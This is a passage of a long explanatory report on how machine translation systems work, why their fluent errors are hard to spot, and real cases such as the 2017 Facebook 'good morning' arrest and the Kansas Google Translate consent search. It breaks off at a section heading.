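# Machine translation errors that caused real harm, and what they show about deploying opaque AI systems

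## How machine translation works and why its errors are hard to see

Machine translation uses software to translate text or speech. The original text is called the source and the translation is called the target. Most people use machine translation for foreign news, messages to relatives and restaurant menus, where mistakes do little harm. Police officers, nurses and immigration officials also use it, often through the same free apps. In 2017 a mistranslated greeting on Facebook led to an arrest. Other errors have put a driver's consent to a search in doubt, or have ended up in asylum papers and in instructions to patients. A mistranslation that could lead a reader to make a harmful decision is called a critical error.

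*Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that Google's products translate around 1 trillion words a month, with more than 1 billion users and almost 250 languages. These are the company's own figures, from an anniversary post, and they come without an error rate. Even if only one word in a million caused a harmful misunderstanding, there would be a million such misunderstandings a month.

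### Three generations of systems

The first computer translations, more than 70 years ago, used a vocabulary of 250 English and Russian words and six grammar rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Machine translation is almost a solved problem*. Statistical methods replaced hand-written rules in the 1990s, and Google Translate used these methods when it launched in 2006. Neural networks began replacing them in about 2016. The service now also uses Google's Gemini large language models. The German sentence *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you") shows how the three generations differ.

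A phrase-based system, the usual kind of statistical translation system, starts with a large collection of sentences paired with human translations. The software uses these pairs to build a table of words and short phrases with their likely translations. To translate a new sentence, it splits the sentence into pieces, looks up each piece, and searches for the combination of translations that scores best, based partly on how commonly those English words follow one another. If the table pairs *schaue* with "look" and *um dich herum* with "around you", the system can easily produce "look around you". Facebook, which abandoned this method in 2017, said a main drawback was that such systems can consider only several words at a time. Translations between languages with very different word orders suffer most. A word that isn't in the table usually stays untranslated in the output.

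Neural machine translation has no phrase table. In the design that Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described, one network (the encoder) turns the source into lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word. Another network (the decoder) produces the translation piece by piece. A component called attention gives more weight, at each step, to the parts of the source that matter most for the next piece. For a source X and a translation made up of the pieces y₁ to y_N, the probability of the whole is a product:

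P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(y_N | y₁ … y_N₋₁, X)

Each factor is the probability of the next piece, given the source and everything produced so far. For the German sentence, a good system gives a high probability to "Look", then to "around" after "Look", then to "you", and finally to a symbol that ends the sentence. The product measures only how probable the translation is, based on the training data, and doesn't test whether it is true to the source.

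Neural machine translation works very well much of the time. Wu and colleagues asked bilingual raters to score translations of isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale of 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the old phrase-based system averaged 4.89, the neural system 5.43 and human translators 5.50. Across the language pairs they tested, the neural system made about 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based one.

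Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose networks that generate text. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) notes that they learn from huge amounts of text in many languages, with a strong bias towards English, and need no paired translations. The user types an instruction to translate, followed by *Schaue um dich herum*, and the model continues the text one piece at a time, ideally with "Look around you". When Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT in March 2023, its worst failures differed from those of dedicated translation systems. It translated into the wrong language, added text, or failed to translate at all.

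That model is long obsolete, and newer ones are much better, but they still make errors. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*, from 2026, reported that Wikipedia editors had found errors in translations that the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, had largely automated with large language models. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish article of October 2026 that draws on BBC interviews, gives figures from the association's own study of 119 articles. People changed 27% of the machine's text before publication. Three in four corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and between 5 and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. The association has an interest in the outcome, but its founder concluded that the texts could not be published without review.

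### Fluent and wrong at once

Researchers judge a translation on fluency and accuracy. Fluency is how naturally it reads, regardless of what the source says. Accuracy, which the research literature calls "adequacy", is how much of the source's meaning it keeps. A translation can score well on one and badly on the other, as the German sentence shows.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) took the sentence from a collection of film subtitles. They gave it to all the phrase-based and neural systems they had trained on five kinds of text.

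| Training text | Phrase-based output | Neural output |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Law | In order to implement dich Schaue. | Sughum gravecorn. |
| Medical | Schaue by dich around. | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 |
| Computing | To Schaue by itself. | Switches to paused. |
| Koran | And you see. | Take heed of your own souls. |

A reader who gets the phrase-based output "Schaue by dich around" learns little about the source but can tell that something went wrong. The neural output "Take heed of your own souls" has nothing to do with the German either, but the reader cannot tell because it is a fluent English sentence. Neural systems sometimes produce obvious nonsense, such as "Sughum gravecorn", and phrase-based systems sometimes produce fluent enough text, such as "And you see". But *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*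 (2019) reported that, on unfamiliar kinds of text, phrase-based output was mostly accurate but not fluent, while neural output was mostly fluent but not accurate.

This happens because each new piece in the product above depends on both the source and the English already produced. A decoder that has processed a great deal of English can continue an English sentence smoothly even when the source contributes almost nothing. GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation* explains that when a system translates into English from a low-resource language (one with little translated text to train on), the plentiful English makes the output fluent, but the shortage of text in the other language can leave the content wildly wrong.

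In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) ran 36 systems on talks in six languages and flagged every output that scored high on an automatic measure of fluency and low on one of accuracy. One Chinese sentence says that crow parents also teach their children these kinds of skills. A neural system translated it as "i'm afraid i'm not going to have to go to bed". A phrase-based system trained on the same general text produced "parents also teach their children the skills like this ?", which is clumsy but roughly right.

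Even the worst system Martindale and colleagues tested produced fluent but inaccurate output in fewer than 2% of segments, and they thought their method overcounted. Neural systems were consistently more prone to this error, though further training on the right kind of text reduced it. The count probably missed sentences with a single disastrous word, because the researchers set the accuracy threshold to catch output about as far from the right translation as a randomly chosen sentence would be.

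Rare errors are also easy to miss, because someone who has read a hundred good translations has little reason to doubt the next one. In a pilot survey reported in *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), readers reacted strongly to clumsy output and much less to wrong meaning. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator quoted by Realtid, had seen an AI translation in which the symbol for "micro" became "milli". That error makes a dose a thousand times too high, but the sentence still reads smoothly.

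### Where the errors come from

Many words have several senses, and translation software can use the wrong one for the context. Ariella Baltié, a legal translator, found an AI translation that rendered *le demandeur*, the plaintiff in a French lawsuit, as "the requester". It also turned "Mrs X, wife of Y" into a statement that X was marrying Y.

Unknown words are a different problem. Koehn and Knowles gave their systems a German clause meaning that the police closed in on a man. The verb, *einkesselte*, did not occur in the training text. The phrase-based system left it untranslated, writing "police einkesselte him", while the neural system wrote "police stabbed him". Neural systems usually split a rare word into smaller pieces and translate from those. On average this helps. In the same experiments, the neural system got 60.1% of never-seen words right, against 53.2% for the phrase-based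 one. But when it fails, Koehn and Knowles write, it "fails silently". Dialect words and slang can be mistranslated in the same way, because the paired texts used in training are mostly in the standard written language.

Mistranslating a small word can do as much damage as mistranslating a rare one. Spanish *llegó* can mean that he, she or it arrived, so an English translation needs a pronoun that the source does not contain. Mixed-up pronouns are among the failings that critics report from asylum applications, according to TRT World's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*. In an account of domestic violence, a swapped pronoun can exchange victim and attacker. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that neural systems also sometimes leave parts of the source untranslated. Koehn and Knowles estimated that their neural system dropped 3,769 of 64,379 source words, while the phrase-based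 system dropped 2,274. If the missing word is "not", the translation reverses the meaning of the sentence but is still good English.

Some systems translate between two languages by going through English, known as a bridge language, because texts paired with English translations are far more plentiful. Any distinction that English doesn't express is lost. The German *Schaue um dich herum* addresses one person, familiarly. "Look around you" could address a friend, a stranger or a crowd, so a system translating the English into French has to choose between *regarde* and *regardez* without knowing who is being addressed. Many newer systems translate directly between languages, but Aliya Bhatia, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the influence of English persists because models learn so much more from English than from other languages.

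All these problems are worse when training data is scarce. Koehn and Knowles measured this effect with BLEU, the standard automatic score. BLEU counts the short runs of words in a machine's output that also occur in a human translation of the same text, and penalizes output that is too short. It gives a word that reverses the meaning no more weight than a harmless one.

When trained on about 400,000 words of English–Spanish text, their neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based system 16.4. With 24 million words the neural system was slightly ahead, and with 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4. With the least training text, it turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. Low-resource languages have amounts of training text near the low end of this range. *Enhancing Neural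 Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024) adds that the available text may be only religious or legal, that automatic pairing of sentences introduces mistakes, and that researchers may lack the reference translations, or even the native speakers, needed to judge how bad the output is. Guerreiro and colleagues found invented content in well over 10% of translations in some language directions.

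BLEU is a poor guide to how dangerous a translation's errors are. Wu and colleagues adjusted one of their systems to score higher on it, and the score rose from 40.35 to 41.16 while the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) gives an example in which a clearly inferior translation earns the same BLEU score as a better one. METEOR, a related score, has a similar problem. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) discusses a tweet whose correct translation ends "may God not forgive you". Twitter's wrong translation scored 0.91 on METEOR and the correct one 0.99, a gap too small to reveal a critical error.

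In 2024, Isaac Caswell, a research scientist at Google Translate, called the translation of single sentences "pretty close to solved" for the languages with most training data, which is probably fair for a news sentence in French. But in the late-2025 podcast episode *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie*, Kocmi called claims that machines equal human translators unreliable, and said that social-media language and error-ridden speech transcripts expose far more weaknesses than earlier tests did. Police stops and asylum interviews produce roughly that kind of speech.

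### Three kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when its users, and often its developers, cannot tell why it gave a particular output or whether that output is right. Opacity covers several distinct problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

Developers often cannot explain why a neural system produced a particular translation. In a phrase-based system, an engineer can look up the phrase-table entry that produced a bad translation. Koehn and Knowles wrote that the reason a neural system chooses a word is "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values". Outsiders know even less about commercial models. Guerreiro and colleagues, for example, could not find out what data ChatGPT was trained on.

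Users who know only one of the two languages cannot check a translation. Someone who reads only the target language cannot compare it with the original, and someone who speaks only the source language cannot read what the software produced. When two such people communicate through a phone, neither can catch an error unless the conversation stops making sense. Gabe Nicholas, a research fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology, cited this as a major reason mistakes in asylum cases go uncaught. François Yvon, a research director at the French research agency CNRS, told the BBC that the real breakthrough will come when systems can also indicate how uncertain a translation is.

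Often, too, nobody keeps a record. An officer who uses a phone to translate at the roadside may not save the words spoken, the translation shown or the software version. Companies keep updating their models, so the same sentence may be translated differently a year later. Without a record, a lawyer who suspects a mistranslation has nothing to examine. Institutions' use of machine translation can also be hard to trace. Bhatia said it was unclear how widely machine translation was used in US immigration processing, and the Justice Department and the immigration enforcement agency did not answer the Thomson Reuters Foundation's questions.

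An engineer who could trace every number the system used to produce "police stabbed him" would not have helped a reader who knew no German. A saved copy of the German text would have let a competent translator find the mistake afterwards, though it would not have prevented it.

### How good the evidence is

The strength of the evidence varies widely across the documented cases. Court records are the best available because both sides can contest what happened, and the file sometimes contains a recording or an interpreter's comparison of the original with the translation. But a judge decides the legal question, which may not require establishing exactly what the software got wrong.

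An official admission of the error by a police force, agency or company ranks next. Institutions rarely invent their own failures, though they may play them down. A press report without such an admission depends on whom the journalist reached and which documents they saw, and ten articles that repeat one original count as one report.

Testimony from advocacy groups needs the most care. These groups work closest to the people affected, and confidentiality often prevents anyone else from checking the files. Ariel Koren, founder of Respond Crisis Translation, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that one of the group's translators had found problems caused by machine translation in an estimated 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. This is one translator's estimate, relayed by the head of an organisation that supplies human translators, and the cases may have reached him because something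 had already gone wrong. The estimate is good reason to think that the problem exists, but it cannot be used as an error rate for asylum cases in general.

Records in all four grades include only errors that somebody noticed, so the known cases probably overrepresent mistakes that were conspicuous or that affected people with a lawyer or a bilingual friend.

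## The 2017 arrest over a Facebook greeting, and similar cases

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook. He was smiling beside a bulldozer, with a cup of coffee and a cigarette, at his work site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the occupied West Bank. His caption was one Arabic word, يصبحهم (*ysabbihhum*), a colloquial way of wishing people a good morning. Israeli police arrested him within about a week on suspicion of incitement.

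The Israeli newspaper Haaretz first reported the arrest on 22 October, and the linguistics blog Language Log quotes the core of its report in *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Magid's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (2017) explains that police connected the translation with the bulldozer because attackers had used such vehicles before. They realized their mistake only while questioning the man. He later deleted the post and declined to comment.

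The police confirmed only part of this account to the news agency AFP. Luba Samri, a police spokeswoman, said officers had detained a Palestinian for questioning over suspected incitement on his Facebook page. She said they "immediately released" him when the suspicion proved false, but Haaretz reported that he was held for a few hours. According to AFP's report, published by Arab News as *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's other details. The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestinian arrested after posting 'Good morning' on Facebook* (2017) reported that police had acknowledged to Haaretz that the man wrote "good morning".

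Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* includes a statement from Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in Facebook's language technologies group. He said that Facebook's translation systems "made an error last week that misinterpreted what this individual posted", and he apologized to the man and his family.

Both the police and the company therefore admitted a mistake. Haaretz is the only source for the claim that connects the two mistakes, which is that officers relied solely on Facebook's translation. Euronews and other outlets repeated the claim without adding evidence. It is still very probably true, since Facebook would be unlikely to apologize for the "disruption" if its translation had played no part in the arrest. But police released the man within hours, so there was no trial at which a lawyer could have asked them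 what they had read and who had read it.

Even the wording of the Hebrew translation is less certain than most retellings suggest. The Jewish Press (2017) gave it as "hurt them", the same as the English translation. A Language Log commenter who had seen a picture of the translated post identified the Hebrew verb as *lifgoa*, which can mean to strike, to harm or to insult. "Attack them" and "hurt them" could both translate it. The commenter added that a related noun, *pigua*, is the everyday Hebrew word for a terrorist attack. An officer reading the Hebrew may therefore have seen something more alarming than "hurt them".

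### What Facebook had announced in August

About ten weeks before the arrest, Facebook announced that neural networks now handled all its translation of posts and comments. They produced 4.5 billion translations a day in more than 2,000 directions (Arabic to Hebrew is one direction, Hebrew to Arabic another). BLEU scores were on average 11% higher in relative terms than with the phrase-based systems, so a score of 30 would rise to about 33. The company gave no separate figure for Arabic. BLEU also doesn't weight errors by the harm they could cause, so the higher average didn't show whether errors such as translating a greeting as a threat had become less common.

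The announcement also described how the software handled words it could not translate. The network put a placeholder in the translation, and the attention component showed which source word the placeholder stood for. The software then replaced the placeholder with that word's translation from a bilingual lexicon, built automatically from the training data. This let Facebook translate the English abbreviation "tmrw" into Spanish as *mañana*. The lexicon barely changed the BLEU score, but users rated the translations higher.

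A lexicon lookup makes the sentence more pleasant to read, which explains why they used it, but it also hides from the reader where the software failed. Leaving the foreign word in place would have shown this.

Slang and dialect were a known difficulty. "We see a lot of informal language and slang acronyms," Ayan had said that August, in remarks repeated in Alphr's *Man arrested because of a Facebook mistranslation* (2017). The new networks' main advantage was that they could use the whole source sentence as context, but a one-word caption offers none. Facebook's engineers hoped that later systems would also take account of a photo posted with the text. The police in Beitar Illit did consider the photo along with the caption, and it made the wrong translation more convincing.

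### How "good morning" may have become "hurt them"

Ayan said that Facebook had "taken steps to address this particular issue", but did not say what the issue was. The company does not appear to have explained the fault since. The explanations below are conjecture, mostly from Arabic speakers and linguists who discussed the case under the Language Log post within three days of Haaretz's report.

The caption literally means something like "may He make them spend the morning". One commenter explained it as short for a common colloquial wish, "may God make them spend the morning well". Two other Arabic words look very much like the caption.

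| Arabic | Meaning | Difference from the caption |
|---|---|---|
| يصبحهم | "(may God) give them a good morning" | none (the caption itself) |
| يذبحهم | "he will slaughter them" | one letter replaced |
| يصبهم | "strike them" or "hurt them" | one letter missing |

The most publicized explanation is that the software confused the greeting with "slaughter". A commenter traced this explanation to Haaretz's Hebrew edition, and it is probably the basis for Magid's remark that a single letter separates the greeting from "hurt them". But "slaughter" is a common Arabic verb, so software that made this mistake should have written "slaughter", not the milder "hurt". Facebook's announcement suggests a possible reason it didn't. To save computing time, the software considered only the most frequent words in the target language and likely translations of each source word. If "slaughter" was not on that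 list, "hurt" might have been the closest word available, but nobody outside the company could check this.

A missing letter fits better because it accounts for both translations without further assumptions. The word that remains, يصبهم, can be translated as "hurt", for example in medical contexts, and the Hebrew verb also means "strike" or "harm". Another commenter wrote that translation engines of the time often wrongly added, dropped or swapped one letter, especially with dialect words and typing errors. However, Facebook's announcement described looking up whole words, which makes a dropped letter harder to explain unless the mistake was already in the training data. A lexicon that had learned "tmrw" from careless typing could have learned a misspelling of "hurt them" in the same way.

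A third proposed explanation doesn't involve a misreading. Large Arabic dictionaries list a rare sense of the caption's verb, "to attack in the morning", which would explain "attack them" well but "hurt them" less well. The commenter who found the entry had never come across this sense, and compared the error to taking "Can you draw them?" as a question about disembowelment. Translation systems learn from paired texts, not dictionaries, so the rare sense would have had to appear in the training data often enough for the system to choose it over the ordinary one.

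Facebook's system may also have translated the Arabic into English and then the English into Hebrew. That would explain why the two translations agree so closely, but not how "hurt them" got into the English. Facebook wrote that it had a separate model for each translation direction, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Haaretz's explanation of the error can be set aside. The newspaper quoted Arabic speakers as saying that an "English transliteration" used by Facebook resembled the verb "to hurt". The Language Log post called this puzzling, since translating Arabic into Hebrew involves no English spelling of Arabic words. The Jewish Chronicle turned the explanation into a claim that Facebook had converted the caption letter by letter. Alphr garbled the story further by saying that the Arabic greeting differs by one letter from the Hebrew for "attack them", although the two languages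 use different alphabets.

One commenter typed the caption into Google Translate and got "Become them". Written Arabic normally leaves out short vowels, so the greeting looks the same as the standard verb "to become". Facebook's and Google's systems both mistranslated the same word, but Google's version was meaningless and so was very unlikely to lead to an arrest.

### Chances to stop the arrest

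Facebook had the earliest chance to warn readers that the translation might be wrong. According to The Alternative Daily's *This Man Was Arrested For Posting 'Good Morning' On Facebook* (2017), it displayed a translation automatically when its software was confident enough, with a link to the original. The picture of the translated post also shows a link for rating the translation, but neither link told readers that it might contain an error. If the lexicon supplied "hurt them", the software had a record of using it, and adding a line such as "this word may be wrong" would have taken little programming. Keeping readers' attention would have been harder, because slang is so common on Facebook that the line would have appeared under a great many harmless posts, and people learn to ignore such warnings.

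Facebook could instead have shown no translation when it was unsure. One commenter recalled that Facebook translated a standard Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas" for months, then stopped translating the phrase. Without a translation, readers miss the meaning of a few greetings, but they can still ask someone what a post says.

The police could have checked the caption in a second translation program for free in less than a minute. If they had seen "Become them" next to "hurt them", they would have known that at least one program was wrong. Programs trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so this is a weak safeguard, but it would probably have worked here.

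The obvious safeguard was to have an Arabic-speaking officer read the post. Any Arabic speaker would know the greeting, according to the commenter who explained its grammar, and police discovered the error within hours of the arrest, so someone who understood the word must have been nearby. A phone call would have taken a few minutes, and police could have kept the man in view while they made it, even though they had good reason to hurry if they feared an attack with a bulldozer. They could also have asked his employer why he was standing next to one.

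The Israeli police needed a human translator only for the few posts that were about to lead to an arrest, and the expense of that would have been trivial. Human translation becomes expensive when it has to cover everything. Gizmodo noted that the Israeli military monitors Palestinians' social media for signs of planned attacks, and no force could have a person read every post. *Lost in translation* (The Copenhagen Post, 2018) reported that Denmark, a country of under six million people, spent 305 million kroner on interpreters for its courts, asylum system and health services in 2016. It also reported that the national auditor had found serious deficiencies among those interpreters.

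A written rule against arresting anyone based only on a machine translation would have taken even less effort. Such rules were rare for years afterwards. In March 2020 CommSOFT, a British language-software company, sent freedom-of-information requests to 68 large public bodies in the UK, asking for their policies on consumer translation tools. Slate reported that none had a policy or monitored how staff used the tools. CommSOFT's business is making machine translation safer, so it had an interest in the result, but public bodies have little reason to falsely deny having a policy.

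### Denmark, 2012: a text message in a terrorism case

Danish police had made a similar mistake five years earlier, with an older kind of software. In September 2012 they arrested eight Kurds whom they accused of collecting more than 140 million kroner for the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the EU lists as a terrorist organization. An investigator questioning one of them, a 50-year-old man, confronted him with a Turkish text message that Google Translate had translated as "I call for a meeting". The interpreter at the interrogation happened to notice that the translation was wrong.

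The man's lawyer, Thorkild Høyer, said that the message was a mass invitation, forwarded from phone to phone, with no personal sender. If he was right, the harm came from the word "I", which made it look as if the suspect was calling the meeting. The man reportedly had a breakdown after the interrogation. Høyer called the use of Google Translate unacceptable in legal proceedings. He argued that Danish law forbids investigators to present suspects with false information, and demanded that all such documents be excluded from the case.

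The Copenhagen Post's *Police admit using Google translation in terror investigation was mistake* (2012), which drew on the newspaper Politiken, quotes Svend Foldager, a Copenhagen police inspector, as saying the investigator "should not have done that". Foldager said he knew of no other instance. Police said the message had played no part in the decision to keep the eight men in custody.

This official admission from the time is good evidence that police used Google Translate, but the evidence about the error itself is weaker. The report never included the Turkish text, and the description of what it meant comes from a defence lawyer. Google Translate still used statistical methods in 2012, and "I call for a meeting" is a natural sentence, so fluent mistranslations predate neural networks, though neural networks made them more common.

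The message had no visible effect on the outcome. A Copenhagen court acquitted all ten men who stood trial, the Associated Press reported. In 2016 an appeals court convicted two and upheld the other eight acquittals, according to Fox News' *Appeals court find 2 guilty in Kurdish terror finance trial* (2016). The two received conditional sentences of four and five years, according to the Associated Press' *2 get conditional jail in Kurdish terror finance case* (2016). None of these reports mentions the text message.

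The investigator could have avoided the error just by showing the Turkish message to the interpreter, who was already in the room, before asking the suspect about the translation.

### South Korea: an insult and a killing

On the evening of 6 September 2021, a 35-year-old Chinese man was drinking in a pub in Jeongeup, South Korea, with a Chinese colleague, her Korean husband and two Chinese acquaintances. The husband did not share a language with the others, so they talked through a translation app. The 35-year-old said in Chinese that they should go out with his colleague again, calling her "older sister", a polite and ordinary form of address. The app translated this as *agassi* instead of *nuna*, the Korean for "older sister".

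*Agassi* means a young unmarried woman. A Korean commenter on Language Log's *Is Korean diverging into two languages?, part 2* explained that it now also means a woman who works in bars, often one who sells sex, and that people who hear it over drinks are likely to take it that way. The husband took it that way and replied, "Why are you looking for an agassi? I have a wife," according to Kim's *'Noona→Agassi' App Translation Error... The Full Story of Jeongeup Brutal Murder*. The two men came to blows. The Chinese man left, bought a weapon at a nearby shop, called the husband to a car park at about two in the morning and stabbed him 13 times. He then turned himself in, and a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

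The killing and the sentence are beyond doubt, but the app's role is much less certain. Kim's article attributes the story to legal circles, and the Korea Herald's report of 3 May 2022, which Language Log quotes at length, attributes the sentence to court officials. Neither names the app or gives the man's original Chinese wording. They also disagree on basic points. The Korea Herald says the Chinese man operated the app and the husband threw the punches. Kim says the husband operated the app and the Chinese man punched him, but a few lines later describes the Chinese man as furious at having been assaulted.

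Some of Language Log's commenters doubted that the software was to blame. One suspected that the app had correctly translated an insult the man intended, but that he had misread who was who at the table. Another tried the Chinese word for "older sister" in six online translators and got several Korean words for "sister", never *agassi*. That test is weak evidence, because it was done eight months later, covered a single word, and may not have included any of the software the men had used. A third pointed out that the court could probably have obtained the app's log, though nobody has published it.

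The evidence is therefore a press account that apparently originated with the court, with no official finding about the software. Even if the app did write *agassi*, it caused only a quarrel. The man then had several hours, and a trip to a shop, in which to change his mind. Slate's retelling said the husband died in the fistfight, which omits those hours and makes the mistranslation look far deadlier than it was.

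The husband could have asked the other man what he meant before taking offence. People should be readier to ask this when a message comes through an app than when someone speaks to them directly. He could also have asked his wife, who was sitting with them, was Chinese, and presumably understood both men.

### Lisbon, 2023: pomegranate or grenade

In October 2023 a 36-year-old Russian-speaking man from Azerbaijan tried to order something made with pomegranate, probably juice, at the Portugália restaurant in Lisbon's Cais do Sodré district. He wrote his request in an app and showed the waiter the Portuguese translation, which mentioned a grenade. The waiter called the police. Five armed officers ordered the man to lie on the ground outside and handcuffed him.

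Donn's *Translation app prompts terror alert in Lisbon* retells the story from that day's Correio da Manhã, a Portuguese newspaper. The waiter knew Portugal was on heightened alert for terrorism. Police took the man to a station, searched his hostel, found nothing and let him go. An eyewitness filmed the arrest. According to NDTV's *Tourist sparks bomb alert at restaurant by confusing pomegranate for grenade*, a police spokesperson confirmed that officers had arrested him as he tried to leave.

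The arrest is well established, but sources disagree on whether the software made a mistake. In Russian, pomegranate is *granat* (гранат) and grenade is *granata* (граната). Asia Economy's *Showing Translation App Leads to Terror Alert... Pomegranate Translated as Suryutan (Grenade)* cites Portuguese police as saying that the man typed the word for pomegranate, and The Independent, relaying the Telegraph, also blamed the app. But according to Wine List Confidential's *Bomb scare after tourist mistranslates drinks order* (2023), he appears to have typed *granata*, in which case the app translated his word correctly.

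Russian grammar may reconcile the two accounts. After a phrase such as "juice from", *granat* ("pomegranate") becomes *granata*, which is also the word for "grenade". The man could therefore have typed "juice from a pomegranate" correctly and had it translated as "grenade", although software that used "juice" as context should have chosen the right meaning. This is a guess, because the text on his phone has not been made public. The Lisbon case is good evidence that a translated note can bring armed police, but without that text it does little to show that machine translation was at fault.

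A picture of the fruit would have prevented the misunderstanding. So would translating the note back into Russian, which might have shown the man the word for grenade before the waiter saw it. The waiter had fewer ways to catch the error because he could not read Russian, and if he believed the note, asking for clarification might have seemed dangerous.

A similar story from Germany has even weaker support. *Perils of computer translation*, a thread on the Straight Dope Message Board, relays German press reports about an Iraqi man on a regional train, a type that splits at a station along the way. He wanted to ask a fellow passenger whether the train would split, and his app produced a German sentence meaning "This train will explode soon". Police evacuated the train and held him overnight. He reportedly spoke a rare Kurdish dialect and had typed in Arabic, so his wording may have been unusual.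 The German sentence comes second-hand from the passenger who raised the alarm, and the Arabic text never became public.

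## Police searches agreed to through a translation app, 2017 to 2025

American police officers use translation apps to ask drivers for permission to search their cars. If the app mistranslates the question, a driver may agree to something other than a search. Unlike the arrests in Beitar Illit and Lisbon, such searches have come before judges since at least 2017, usually with a recording of the stop.

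The rulings cover an unrepresentative group of stops, because drivers contest a search only when police found something and prosecutors want to use it. Drivers who misunderstood the request to search but had nothing illegal in the car drove on, and their stops never came before a judge.

### Consent and good faith

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A search without a warrant counts as unreasonable unless one of a few exceptions, such as consent, applies. The government has to prove consent. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas required it to be "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", without duress or coercion. Giving way to an officer's authority isn't enough, but police need not tell people that they may refuse. Judges weigh all the circumstances, including any language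 barrier.

Courts have used different tests for consent. The Kansas court wanted proof that the driver had understood the question, but in *United States v. Garcia-Garcia* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit asked whether a reasonable officer would have believed that the suspect understood and agreed. A suspect who misunderstood but showed no sign of it could win under the Kansas test and lose under the Eighth Circuit's.

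When a search breaks these rules, a judge can suppress the evidence, which means prosecutors cannot use it. Suppression is meant to deter police misconduct. Under the good-faith exception, prosecutors can still use the evidence if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. Orin Kerr, a law professor, gives the example of *Herring v. United States* in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*. Police arrested a man because a database wrongly listed a warrant for him, and the Supreme Court let prosecutors use what the officers found.

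### Kansas: "Can I find the car"

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a Hyundai with a suspended registration on Interstate 70 in Kansas. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, asked if the trooper spoke Spanish. Wolting did not, so he brought Cruz-Zamora to the patrol car and typed English questions into Google Translate on a laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen, sometimes aloud, and answered in Spanish or a little English.

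The translation app worked well enough for Wolting to learn that the driver, Cruz-Zamora, came from El Paso and was on his way to see an uncle in Kansas City. Wolting gave him a warning and said "Adios", then called him back for more questions. Cruz-Zamora said he had $7,700 in cash in the car to buy another vehicle. Wolting then typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the Hyundai. By Wolting's account, Cruz-Zamora replied "yeah, yeah, go" and told him not to steal his money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

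Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The English verb can mean to look through something or to look for it, but *buscar* means to look for. The same program translated the Spanish question back into English as "Can I find the car". Sara Gardner, a professional interpreter who testified at the hearing, said that Google Translate translates only literally and cannot take context into account. That is too sweeping for a neural system, but the software had no information about the traffic stop that made Wolting's meaning clear.

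The patrol car's camera recorded the conversation and the sound of typing, but nobody saved what Wolting typed or what the screen showed. "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" is therefore a reconstruction that depends on the memory of an officer who was unsure of one word, and on a program that Google keeps changing.

According to the transcript, shortly before he agreed to the search, Cruz-Zamora said in Spanish that something was in front of the car "because I'm going to look for it", and then asked "¿Cómo?", which can mean "how?" or "what do you mean?" Wolting asked whether he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora said, "Ah, okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." His earlier remark about looking for something suggests that the screen had shown a form of *buscar*, although Judge Carlos Murguia did not draw that conclusion. But Cruz-Zamora agreed only after Wolting typed again, and that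 message may have been a clearer question or the same one.

Gardner counted nine times during the stop when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. Murguia found that Cruz-Zamora had some basic grasp of what Wolting wanted, but that the government had not proved consent. Cruz-Zamora stood by the roadside during the search without objecting, but he testified that he did not know he had a choice, and Murguia refused to treat his compliance as agreement.

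The best evidence against this conclusion is the remark about the money. If Wolting remembered it correctly, Cruz-Zamora knew that the trooper was about to go into the car, because the cash was there. But the remark doesn't show whether Cruz-Zamora thought Wolting was asking him or telling him, and a driver consents only if he is asked and can say no. Murguia recorded the remark but did not discuss it in his reasoning, and he suppressed the drugs as evidence.

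### The same verb in Texas and in an older case

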